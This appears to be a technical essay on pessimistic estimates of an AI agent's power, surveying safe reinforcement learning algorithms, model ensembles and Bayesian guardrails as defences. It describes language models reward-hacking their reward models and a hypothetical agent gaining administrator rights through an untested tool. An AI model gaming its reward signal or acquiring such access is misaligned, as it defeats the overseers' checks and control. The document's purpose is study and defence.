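Practical algorithms give each action in each state its own margin, rather than using a single ε for the whole world, and add up the margins along the path a policy takes. An action tried 4 times has a margin 50 times as wide as one tried 10,000 times. Estimating power also involves searching for the best policy, and a wide margin raises a path's estimated value just as a high reward would. The search therefore favours paths through rarely tried actions, and these actions tend to dominate a pessimistic estimate of power. Exploration algorithms use the same calculation for the opposite purpose, to encourage the agent to try those actions, and there it is called optimism.

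### OptPess-LP step by step

Most of the theory on pessimistic bounds is about cost. A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent a cost as well as a reward at each step, and limits the expected total cost of an episode to τ. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents OptPess-LP, an algorithm that learns in this setting while staying within the limit.

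The world has S states and A actions, and the agent acts for K episodes of H steps each. It observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost after every action, but it starts without knowing their averages or the transition probabilities. It does need to know one safe policy in advance, with an expected cost c₀ below τ, and it needs to know c₀ or an upper bound on it that is also below τ. Before each episode, the algorithm does the following:

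1. It counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state at each step of an episode. From these records it estimates rewards, costs and transition probabilities.
2. For an action taken N times, it calculates a margin β = √(Z/N), where Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ). If N is zero, it uses 1 instead.
3. It adds (1 + HS)β to the estimated cost. One β covers error in the cost itself. The remaining HSβ covers error in the transitions, because each of the S next-state probabilities could be wrong by β, and reaching the wrong state could add up to H in later costs.
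4. It adds an even larger multiple of β to the estimated reward, to encourage exploration.
5. It calculates the pessimistic cost of the known safe policy. If this is at least halfway from c₀ to τ, the agent runs the safe policy again. Otherwise, the algorithm considers every policy with a pessimistic cost of at most τ and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward, using linear programming.

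With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the limit, though a single episode can still exceed it by chance. The proof shows that the pessimistic cost of any policy, calculated in the estimated model, is at least its true cost. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a margin on cost alone wouldn't be enough, because the agent might know exactly how costly a room is but underestimate its chance of ending up there.

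Liu and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the total reward the agent loses compared with the best policy within the limit:

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^3}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK} + \frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{(\tau-c_0)^2,\ \tau-c_0\}}\right)$$

The Õ notation leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode eventually falls as 1/√K, so the agent learns to perform well, but learning is slow if the safe policy is already close to the limit.

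The margins can be very large. For 100 million episodes of 10 steps each in a world with 10 states and 4 actions, with δ = 0.05, the cost margin after N visits is about 576/√N. After 10,000 visits it is still 5.8, although the true average cost of a step can't be more than 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes about 33 million visits.

Later algorithms have narrower margins. The earlier method DOPE used a transition margin proportional to H. Yu and colleagues' version, DOPE+, reduces the margin's leading term to a multiple of √H by accounting for how much the value of the next state varies. This lowers the main term of the regret bound from H³ to H^2.5. In their comparison over 200,000 episodes in a three-state world, both methods stayed within the cost limit, and DOPE+ lost less reward. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves a similar safety guarantee for learned models of larger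 worlds, provided the models' uncertainty estimates are well calibrated.

### Replacing cost with power

None of these papers limits power, but we can check which parts of the proof would still work for power. Suppose the designers choose a list of auxiliary goals with rewards between 0 and 1, and define the power of a state as the average, over these goals, of the best total reward the agent could get in the rest of the episode. The cost of being in a state is then its power, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

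The upper bound still works. For an auxiliary goal R, let

$$U_R(s) = \max_\pi V^\pi(s;\ R + HS\beta,\ \hat P)$$

where P̂ is the estimated transition function. The designers wrote R, so only the transitions need a margin. Liu and colleagues' inequality holds for every policy, including whichever one is truly best for R. The pessimistic value of that policy is at least its true value, and the maximum over all policies is at least as high as that. Averaging over the goals preserves the inequality. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least as high as the true power in every state, even if nobody knows which policies are best. This is a proof about power itself, but only for worlds with a finite number of states and for measures built from rewards. It doesn't cover empowerment.

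The safety guarantee also carries over, because the algorithm can use this upper bound as its pessimistic cost. But the known safe policy is harder to provide. Designers can get a good estimate of a policy's cost by running it many times, but they learn little from a thousand uneventful runs about what else the agent's permissions would have allowed. They would need some other reason to believe the starting policy involves little power, such as having built the system without a network connection.

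The regret bound does not carry over to power estimates because its proof relies on the agent running the policy it has just evaluated. If the estimate is too high because the policy includes a rarely tried action, running the policy provides data about that action and the margin shrinks. But a power estimate depends on policies that the agent isn't running and that its designers may hope it never runs.

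Suppose the software agent runs its familiar script 10,000 times while the unfamiliar tool remains available. It learns a lot about the script but nothing about the tool. Its estimated power stays near the maximum because it could still use the tool. The algorithm may therefore keep choosing the safe policy in step 5 forever. The agent stays within its power limit but never improves, and its regret can grow in proportion to K.

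Measuring power relative to doing nothing doesn't solve this, because the difference between two upper bounds is zero when both are at the maximum. A cautious estimate of how much an action increases power has to subtract a lower bound on power after doing nothing from an upper bound on power after the action.

An agent could bring its upper bound down by exploring, but it would have to explore very widely. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that explores without a reward function and must afterwards find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function it is given. The algorithm takes each state in turn, learns policies that reach it, and then runs a random mixture of these policies to collect data. It can ignore states that no policy is likely to reach, but with 100 states, 10 steps and an allowed error of 0.1 in total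 reward, it must still learn about any state that some policy could reach with a probability of at least 1 in 200,000.

Jin and colleagues prove that this takes about S times as much data as learning to pursue a single known reward function. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) argues that the extra factor disappears in worlds with a certain linear structure. Learning to pursue a short, fixed list of auxiliary goals should also take less data than learning to pursue every possible reward function. But the agent would still have to practise the things that make it powerful. For example, it would learn how much administrator rights let it do by using them. Collecting that data in a sandbox would be safer, if the sandbox is realistic enough.

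Designers could instead count only the policies the agent already knows. This leaves out flukes such as picking the winning lottery ticket, an example from Turner and colleagues. But the resulting number rises as the agent learns, so it isn't an upper bound on the agent's later power.

### Recent work on uncertain limits

Several results from 2025 and 2026 relax the assumptions behind OptPess-LP. They all deal with cost or similar constraints and have not been tested on power.

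One approach lets the agent try a new policy before it has shown that the policy is safe. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) analyses an algorithm that chooses at random between a safe policy and a new one at the start of each episode. Suppose the limit is 10, the safe policy costs at most 6 and the pessimistic cost of the new policy is 14. Choosing each with probability one half gives an expected cost of at most 10. This is reasonable if costs simply add up over many episodes, but much less reassuring for power, because an agent that gains administrator rights in one episode might use them to do something irreversible.

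Zuo and Stradi also reduce the extra regret caused by starting with a policy close to the limit. Their algorithm first searches, without exceeding the limit, for a policy further below it, then uses that as its safe policy. Let d be the gap between the original policy's cost and the limit, and ρ the largest gap any policy can achieve. The regret bound over T episodes falls from about √T/d to √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), and they prove that no safe algorithm can do better, apart from constants, logarithms and factors such as the number of states. If d is 0.1, ρ is 1 and there are a million episodes, these formulas give 10,000 and 1,010.

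A limit on each step suits irreversible actions better than a limit on the average, because a step under the limit can't make up for a later one over it. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as safe only if its average cost is within the limit and every state it could lead to also has a safe action available. The paper's algorithm doesn't need to know a safe policy in advance, but it allows any action that it hasn't yet shown to be unsafe. The agent therefore breaks the limit while it learns, by a total amount that grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

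*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring power over many goals. Its agent explores once, using only policies within the cost limit. It can then find a nearly optimal safe policy for any weighting of several objectives, without collecting more data. This method is useful for choosing what the agent should do, but it would underestimate the agent's power because it leaves out everything the agent could achieve by breaking the limit.

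The limit may be uncertain too, since nobody knows exactly how much power is too much. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) studies an agent that has to estimate its safety thresholds from noisy observations, as a self-driving car might on unfamiliar roads. The agent can add a margin to make the estimated thresholds stricter, or subtract one to make them looser. Stricter thresholds reduce violations but also reduce reward. Even then, the guarantee allows total violations to grow with the square root of the number of episodes, and good episodes can cancel out bad ones in that total. The method also needs regular observations of the true threshold, and it isn't clear what could provide them for a limit on power.

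## Ensembles and sampled models

The margins in OptPess-LP shrink each time the agent repeats an action in the same state. An agent that sees the world through a camera almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it can't usefully count repeated actions. Its world model is usually a neural network, which predicts an outcome for any action, familiar or not, without indicating how much evidence supports the prediction. A common solution is to use several models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

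### From several models to one estimate

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state. The width of each distribution represents how much the next state depends on chance. The networks' predictions converge where there is plenty of data and tend to differ where there isn't, so the differences between them represent model uncertainty.

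A designer could use an ensemble to estimate power as follows:

1. Train several world models, or draw several from a posterior, which gives each candidate model a probability based on the data.
2. Calculate the agent's power in each model separately, both after the action it is considering and after doing nothing.
3. Combine the results into one high estimate and use it to set the penalty.

The agent's power has to be computed in each model before the models are combined, because combining them first can hide power that the agent has in every model, as in the example of the two buttons and the vault.

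A version that needs less computation skips the world models and trains several networks to estimate Q-values directly. *Some Supervision Required* (Tai, Terry and colleagues, 2022) gets an upper bound on a Q-value by adding an uncertainty term to the estimate. In one variant, the term comes from the disagreement between the networks. The paper uses the bound to decide when a learning agent should copy an existing policy. That purpose is unrelated to safety, but a pessimistic power estimate also needs a high estimate of attainable value. However, the paper's Q-values assume the agent keeps its current policy, whereas power depends on the best policy available.

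Applying these techniques to power is plausible but untested.

### Maximum, quantile or mean plus spread

The example of the software agent choosing between a script and an unfamiliar tool shows how much the combining rule matters. As before, the tool gives the agent a power of 1, 2 or 10 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each unit of power above 1 reduces the agent's reward by one unit.

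| Rule | Estimated power with the tool | Tool's score | Script's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2 | 6.8 | 4.91 | Tool |
| 90 per cent quantile | 2 | 7 | 4.8 | Tool |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 4.84 | 4.16 | 4.80 | Script |
| 95 per cent quantile | 10 | −1 | 4.7 | Script |
| Maximum | 10 | −1 | 4.7 | Script |

The 90 per cent quantile is lower than the mean, so using it is less cautious than averaging. Model C, in which the tool amounts to administrator rights, has a probability of exactly 10 per cent, so the quantile excludes it. A quantile gives no protection against anything rarer than its cut-off. Adding a multiple of the spread instead lets a rare model raise the estimate gradually. The maximum ignores probabilities. It would still be 10 if C had a probability of one in a million, so a single absurd model on the list could stop the agent from ever using the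 tool.

### How many models are enough

An agent that samples models sees only the models it draws, not these probabilities. Five draws miss model C with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The maximum is then at most 2, and the agent uses the tool. Adding a multiple of the spread doesn't reliably prevent this. If the draws are three As and two Bs, the agent switches to the script only if the multiple exceeds about 6.8. If all five are A, the spread is zero and no multiple makes the agent switch.

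The agent needs 22 draws for a 90 per cent chance of including C. For a model with a small probability p, the number of draws needed for the same chance is roughly 2.3/p, so a model with a probability of 1 per cent needs about 230. Each draw takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to find the best policy for every auxiliary goal to calculate its power in that model. With the 30 goals of the AUP gridworlds, 22 models would require solving 660 planning problems.

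Sampling does provide one guarantee about power itself if the posterior is correct, because the true world is then like one more draw from it. With five sampled models, the true world is a sixth draw, and each of the six is equally likely to have the highest power. The probability that the true power exceeds the highest sampled value is therefore at most 1 in 6. With nineteen samples, it is at most 1 in 20. This holds only for an action chosen before the draws are seen. An agent that compares a hundred unfamiliar tools will tend to pick one whose draws happen to be low, which makes an underestimate more likely for that tool.

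It also matters whether the agent keeps the same models. Suppose it draws five new ones at every training step and uses the maximum. Model C then appears in 41 per cent of steps. On average, the tool's penalty is about 4.2 and its score 3.8, while the script scores about 4.8, so the agent learns to use the script. An agent that draws five models once and keeps them has a 59 per cent chance of never drawing C.

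### LAMBDA

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) applies the maximum rule to cost in an agent called LAMBDA. Its world model predicts the 64-by-64-pixel images a robot will see, along with rewards and costs. Training several copies of such a large network takes a lot of memory and computation, so LAMBDA trains one and approximates a posterior from it. The method fits a normal distribution to the nearby values that the network's weights move among during training, and each draw gives a slightly different world model.

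At each update, LAMBDA draws five models. In each one, it simulates 15 steps from the same starting state with the same policy and uses learned value estimates for what comes later. It then takes the highest of the five reward estimates to encourage exploration and the highest of the five cost estimates for safety. These two estimates may come from different models. LAMBDA then adjusts the policy to increase the reward estimate, with a weight on cost that rises while the cost estimate is above the limit.

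The tests used six tasks from Safety-Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles. The limit was an average cost of 25 per episode. LAMBDA finished training with costs between 9.1 and 23.1 and was the only method tested that met the limit in all six tasks. CPO, a standard method that doesn't use a world model, exceeded it in every task.

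LAMBDA failed to learn the pushing task, where it earned about an eighth of CPO's reward, because the box hid the goal from the robot's camera. It solved the task safely once As and colleagues made the box partly transparent. A version without the cost limit had also failed with the original box, so overcaution wasn't the cause.

Another version averaged the five models' predictions instead of taking the highest estimates. It generally found policies that were less safe and earned lower rewards, and it never solved the button-pressing task. This supports the design as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism, because averaging also removed the optimism about reward.

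LAMBDA has two other weaknesses. It assumes that the true world is one its posterior can produce, and it meets the cost limit only by the end of training. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) tested it on three tasks with extra obstacles, where it took about 1.5 million steps to get within the limit. The paper's own method, CERL, stayed within the limit throughout.

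### What has replaced it

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reached nearly zero cost on a range of tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a newer benchmark of the same kind. It uses a single world model. One version simulates many sequences of actions, discards those whose predicted cost exceeds the limit, and looks for the highest reward among the rest. Huang and colleagues attribute LAMBDA's weaker results partly to its older world model, which handles signals of very different sizes poorly. This suggests that using a better model can improve safety more than taking the worst prediction from five mediocre ones, at least for costs, which the agent can observe.

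The group behind LAMBDA has since worked on staying safe during learning, first with ActSafe and then with SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. SOOPER starts with a cautious fallback policy. Ideally, it would find the highest cost that this policy could have in any plausible world model, but that search is intractable. It instead uses one average model and adds a charge for uncertainty at every step:

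$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \kappa\,\sigma(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

Here c is the cost, σ measures how uncertain the model is about the next state, and κ is a fixed multiplier. The paper proves that this sum is at least as high as the cost in the worst plausible model. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to the pessimistic cost of taking the action and then following the fallback policy. If the total reaches the budget, the fallback policy takes over.

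The proof requires the true world to stay within the model's stated range of uncertainty everywhere, with high probability. It also requires a large κ, because the formula for κ includes the factor γ/(1−γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. To use the same idea for power, a designer could replace the cost with the reward for each auxiliary goal and search for the best policy. This extension is plausible, but the proof covers only the fallback policy, and a power estimate would need a proof that covers every policy in the search.

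Some uses of disagreement among models would make a power estimate worse. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* describes methods that keep bad predictions out of training by simulating only situations where the model's uncertainty is low enough. A power estimate that stopped simulating at the same point would count everything beyond it as worthless, including whatever is behind a login page the agent has never got past. A pessimistic estimate would have to assign the highest possible value wherever the simulation stops.

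### Worst cases that no single model contains

LAMBDA can combine a reward from one model with a cost from another. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study a related problem in agents that learn from a fixed dataset. SAC-N, an existing method, trains N networks to estimate Q-values and uses the lowest estimate for each action. The lowest estimates for different actions may come from different networks, so together they can form a set of values that no single network predicts.

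The same problem would affect an estimate of power over several goals. Suppose one auxiliary goal is worth 10 in model 1 and 0 in model 2, and another is worth 0 in model 1 and 10 in model 2. Taking each goal's maximum across the models and then averaging over the goals gives 10. Averaging over the goals within each model and then taking the maximum gives 5. Both results are upper bounds over the two models, but the first method doubles the penalty by combining values that do not occur together in either model.

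Chenreddy and Delage's framework, ERSAC, offers two alternatives. One uses the single network whose estimates are worst for the agent's whole policy. The other draws an ellipsoid around the networks' estimates, to account for how the values of different actions vary together, and uses the worst point inside it. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and a reference policy (the optimal one in RiverSwim) scores 100. The ellipsoid for these results covers 90 per cent of the networks.

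| Task and amount of data | Lowest estimate for each action | Worst single network | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 records per state | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| RiverSwim, 1,000 records per state | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 records | 69 | 74 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 records | 98 | 100 | 104 |

The choice of method matters most when data is scarce. An ellipsoid covering 90 per cent of the networks also did better than one covering all of them, with 60 against 55 on the smallest RiverSwim dataset. Chenreddy and Delage think this is because the smaller ellipsoid avoids excess pessimism by leaving out unusual networks. Leaving them out makes sense for reward, but a designer should be wary of doing it for power, because in the software agent's case the unusual 10 per cent is model C.

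ERSAC used 100 networks for the small tasks, far more than LAMBDA's five draws. For larger tasks, it can use an epinet, a single network with a small add-on that turns random numbers into different plausible estimates. One form of the epinet calculates the ellipsoid directly, without drawing samples. On LunarLander, this form took 0.10 seconds per round of training, compared with 0.56 seconds for the ellipsoid built from an ensemble, and performed similarly.

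### Ensembles of reward models

Some of the clearest evidence on how ensembles fail comes from language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. The language model may find responses that the reward model overrates, so that real quality falls while the score keeps rising, a problem called reward hacking or overoptimisation. Caution here therefore means using a low estimate of quality.

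In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained five smaller ones on its preferences, with the same data but different random seeds. In some runs, they made a quarter of the preference labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people. They compared three ways of combining the five models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

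In one set of tests, a language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three did better than a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

When Coste and colleagues trained the language model with reinforcement learning instead, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour did. With a single reward model, this took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five reward models grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when the language model trained on the mean, but by only about 20 per cent under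 the variance rule. Training on the mean had pushed the language model towards responses that only some of the reward models overrated.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got less encouraging results in *Helping or Herding?*, using preferences from real people. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained networks five separate times. These models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretrained networks each picked the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time in two of the three tasks.

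Ensembles of five separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles that shared their pretraining. On a summarisation task, responses picked using the separately pretrained ensembles beat the original model's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3 per cent for a single reward model. The rule for combining scores made little difference, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. In Coste and colleagues' tests, the mean overoptimised only when the labels were noisy, so random labelling errors may explain part of the contrast with their results.

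Newer methods mostly try to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one network three separate output layers and finds that this reduces overoptimisation compared with a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews work that found small sets of add-on weights, known as LoRA, more effective against reward hacking than separate output layers. In both approaches, the ensemble members share most of a network, so given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about shared pretraining, they probably share many of its mistakes.

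### When the members agree and are wrong

Eisenstein and colleagues found several forms of reward hacking that even their most varied ensembles didn't prevent. A chatbot came to write about 50 per cent of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8 per cent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and contained more text copied from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was little disagreement for any combining rule to use.

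They suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate wrongly in the same way. Training then moves the language model into those regions.

Adding more members doesn't solve this. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.9. The spread within the ensemble is about √(1 − 0.9), or 0.32, however many members it has. The error of the average has a standard deviation of 0.96 with five members and 0.95 with a hundred, so the true uncertainty is about three times the spread in both cases.

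Power estimates are especially prone to this problem. Suppose an agent's records contain 10,000 failed logins and no successful ones. Every network trained on them can fit the data by predicting an error message for any password, including the correct one. Their predictions agree, so the spread is close to zero, and an estimate based on it adds no penalty even though the correct password would give the agent administrator rights.

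Designers can make the members more varied. Pretraining the members separately helped with reward models. The epinet in ERSAC includes a fixed random component that keeps its estimates different where data is sparse. But random variation produces arbitrary differences, and few are likely to resemble the effect of having a working administrator account. A designer who suspects that the unfamiliar tool gives such access can add model C to the ensemble by hand and use the maximum rule, so that the estimate doesn't depend on sampling that model by chance.

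## Bayesian posteriors over world models

A designer who adds model C to an ensemble by hand still has to decide how much weight to give it. Averaging gives C too little weight to change the software agent's choice, while the maximum rule ignores C's probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees for two rules between these extremes. The results concern the probability of harm, but both rules extend to power.

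They compare the problem to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote goes wrong if that member is in the minority, but acting on the most alarming forecast is always safe. In practice some theories are more probable than others, so the two rules weigh how alarming a theory is against how probable it is.

The agent starts with a list of world models, which may be infinitely long as long as someone could number its entries. The prior gives each model i a probability P(i) before any data arrive. After data D, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

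$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{P(i)\,P_i(D)}{\sum_j P(j)\,P_j(D)}$$

where P_i(D) is the probability that model i assigned to those data. One model on the list, i*, is true. Each model also predicts the probability h_i(a) that an action a will cause harm. A guardrail blocks the action if the estimated harm is above a limit, so it needs an estimate at least as high as the harm in the true model, without knowing which model that is.

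### The product rule for independent data

The first rule multiplies each model's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, picks the model with the largest product, and uses that model's probability of harm as the estimate. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. They assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the true model has a prior above zero, and that no two models predict the same distribution of data.

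Under these conditions, a theorem by Joseph Doob implies that the posterior of the true model approaches 1, so it eventually stays larger than the posterior of any other model. From then on, another model can have the largest product only if it predicts more harm than the true model does. The estimate is therefore either correct or too high.

This argument applies to more than harm, because Bengio and colleagues state its key step as a lemma about any bounded, non-negative function of the model and the data. POWER fits that description if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does empowerment if the agent has a finite number of actions and a fixed horizon. The same result therefore holds for both measures of power, given the same three conditions.

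The lemma also covers the increase in power relative to doing nothing, with decreases counted as zero. The agent can calculate this increase separately in each model and then apply the product rule, which avoids the problem of subtracting one confidence bound from another.

The same N works for every action and every measure of power, since it depends only on when the true model becomes the most probable. But nobody can tell from the data whether this has happened. How long it takes depends on how much the models' predictions differ. Suppose a lock opens on 50 per cent of tries, a rival model predicts 60 per cent, and the prior favours the rival by 1,000 to 1. Each try shifts the natural logarithm of the odds towards the true model by about 0.02 on average, so the two models become equally probable after roughly 340 tries.

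The third condition is the hardest to meet for power. If the software agent has never used the unfamiliar tool, models A, B and C may all predict the same data, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior. Suppose C is true, but the prior gives it only 0.05 and gives A 0.65. The products for the tool are 0.65 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C, so the rule picks A and estimates the tool's power at 1 when it is 10. Even the plain average would be higher, at 1.75.

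### The α rule for data the agent influences

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. The second rule allows for this, and it also allows different models to predict the same data. It ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps the nth model, iₙ, if

$$P(i_n \mid D) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(i_m \mid D)$$

A model stays if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every model ranked above it. The estimate is the highest harm probability among the models that stay. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the estimate more cautious.

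By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior of the true model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model is in the set at every step. The proof uses W = 1/P(i* | D), which rises when the true model's posterior probability falls. If the true model generates the data, W never increases on average. For example, suppose a coin is fair, a rival model gives heads a probability of 90 per cent, and each model has a prior of 1/2, so W starts at 2. Heads raises W to 2.8 and tails lowers it to 1.2. These are equally likely, so the average is still 2.

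By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a quantity ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. With k = 1/δ, the true model's posterior stays above δ times its prior forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The set contains every model with a posterior of at least α, because the sum on the right of the formula can't exceed 1. So if α is below δ times the true model's prior, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

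This result applies to power even more directly than the first one. If the true model is in the set, the highest power in the set is at least the true power. The same reasoning bounds any other quantity, so the lowest reward in the set is at most the true reward. The power bound also holds for all actions at once, so an agent that picks the tool with the lowest power estimate keeps the guarantee, unlike one that relies on a few sampled models.

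The set is always finite. With α = 0.001 and a most probable model at 0.5, it contains at most 693 models.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a version of the product rule for dependent data, but it is much weaker because it divides the largest product by δ times the true model's prior. In the software agent's case, with C true and δ = 0.05, the largest product is 1 and the bound is 200, even though the highest power in any model is 10.

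### Applying the rules to the three models

The table applies both rules to the original example, in which A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. As before, each unit of power above 1 reduces the score by 1.

| Rule | Models that set the tool's estimate | Estimated power with the tool | Tool's score | Script's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | all, by probability | 2.2 | 6.8 | 4.91 | Tool |
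| Product rule | C | 10 | −1 | 5 | Script |
| α above 1/3 | A | 1 | 8 | 5 | Tool |
| α above 0.1, up to 1/3 | A and B | 2 | 7 | 4.8 | Tool |
| α of 0.1 or less | A, B and C | 10 | −1 | 4.7 | Script |

The product rule picks C for the tool because 0.1 × 10 is larger than 0.6 × 1 or 0.3 × 2. For the script it picks A, which gives an estimate of 1, slightly below the average of 1.09. A rule designed to be pessimistic can therefore give a less cautious estimate than averaging for some actions.

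Setting α to 0.1 is enough to include C, but not for the guarantee. If C is true and its prior is 0.1, a 95 per cent guarantee needs α below 0.005. The smaller α allows for unlucky observations. Suppose C assigns the first observation a probability of 5 per cent, its only rival assigns it 100 per cent, and the two models make identical predictions afterwards. That observation lowers C's probability from 0.1 to about 0.0055, where it stays. C then drops out permanently if α is 0.1, but remains if α is just under 0.005. Bengio and colleagues use a similar example to show that the bound on the posterior can't be improved in general.

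### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated gambling machine with 10 arms. Each arm has 10 visible features, each either 0 or 1. A hidden list of 10 zeros and ones marks which features count. The reward for pulling an arm is the number of its marked features that equal 1, plus random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a world model, and all are equally probable at first. With so few models, the posterior can be calculated exactly.

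The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, set near the average reward of the best arm. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls but ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail blocks every arm. The results below come from 10,000 episodes at each of several limits on the estimated probability of an explosion.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
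|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate in the set, α near 0 | few | low |
| Highest estimate in the set, middling α | similar to the posterior average | similar to the posterior average |
| Highest estimate in the set, α near 1 | frequent | higher, until early deaths reduce it |
| Product rule | few | low |
| Posterior average | none at strict limits, frequent at looser ones | generally below the true model's |
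| True model, which a real agent wouldn't have | almost none at strict limits, many at a limit of 0.1 | generally above the posterior average's |

With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, even at the looser limits, because of the prior. Each hidden list starts with a probability of 1/1,024, so a 95 per cent guarantee needs α below about 0.00005. With α that small, the set at the first pull contains all 1,024 lists, including the all-ones list, which gives every arm its highest possible reward. If the guardrail blocks every arm then, the episode ends before the agent has learned anything.

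A larger α removes more models, but the choice of which to remove can be arbitrary. With α = 0.01, the set contains only 100 of the 1,024 lists at the first pull, when all the lists are equally probable.

Intermediate values of α had no clear advantage over averaging. They sometimes led to more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. There were many deaths at a limit of 0.1, even with the true model, because the risk accumulates over repeated pulls. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk on each of 25 pulls has a 93 per cent chance of dying.

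In a separate test, the agent pulled arms at random and the researchers compared the estimates with the true probabilities. For larger α, the estimates were high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was due to the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, the estimates were usually too low. A power penalty with the same pattern would be reliable for ordinary actions but not for those that give the agent the most power.

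The experiment is about harm, and it is easier than estimating power because an explosion is immediate and visible. Pulling one arm also teaches the agent about the others, whereas running the familiar script doesn't teach it about its other options.

### When the true model is missing

Both theorems assume that the true model is on the list. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise, using the example of an agent that observes tosses of a fair coin but considers only two biased models, one favouring heads and the other tails. If the biases are 90 per cent each way, a lead of three heads gives odds of 729 to 1 for the first model, and a later lead of three tails gives the same odds for the second. The agent keeps switching between the two wrong models, nearly certain of each in turn.

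*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the paper, argues that this condition makes the guarantee nearly circular, because designers could confirm that the list contains an accurate model of everything relevant to harm only if they already had the assurance the theorem was supposed to provide. This is a good reason not to treat the bound as proof that a deployed system is safe. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with independent data, the posterior still settles on the models whose predictions are closest to the truth. But even the closest model could badly understate power, as in the failed-login example.

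For power, the condition can be a little weaker. The proof for the α rule uses only the true model's predictions about the data the agent actually receives, so a false model that makes the same predictions about those data stays in the set just as reliably. If the false model also gives the agent at least as much power as the true model does, the estimate is high enough. Designers therefore don't have to know exactly what administrator rights would allow. They can include a model that exaggerates those rights, provided its predictions are correct for everything the agent observes.

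Such models also need a prior probability. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* suggests a prior that halves a model's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. A model with a 100-bit description would then have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and a 95 per cent guarantee would need α to be around 4 × 10⁻³². The limit on the size of the set, 693 models in the earlier example, would rise to about 10³¹. Some models in the set would probably assign enormous power to almost any untested tool.

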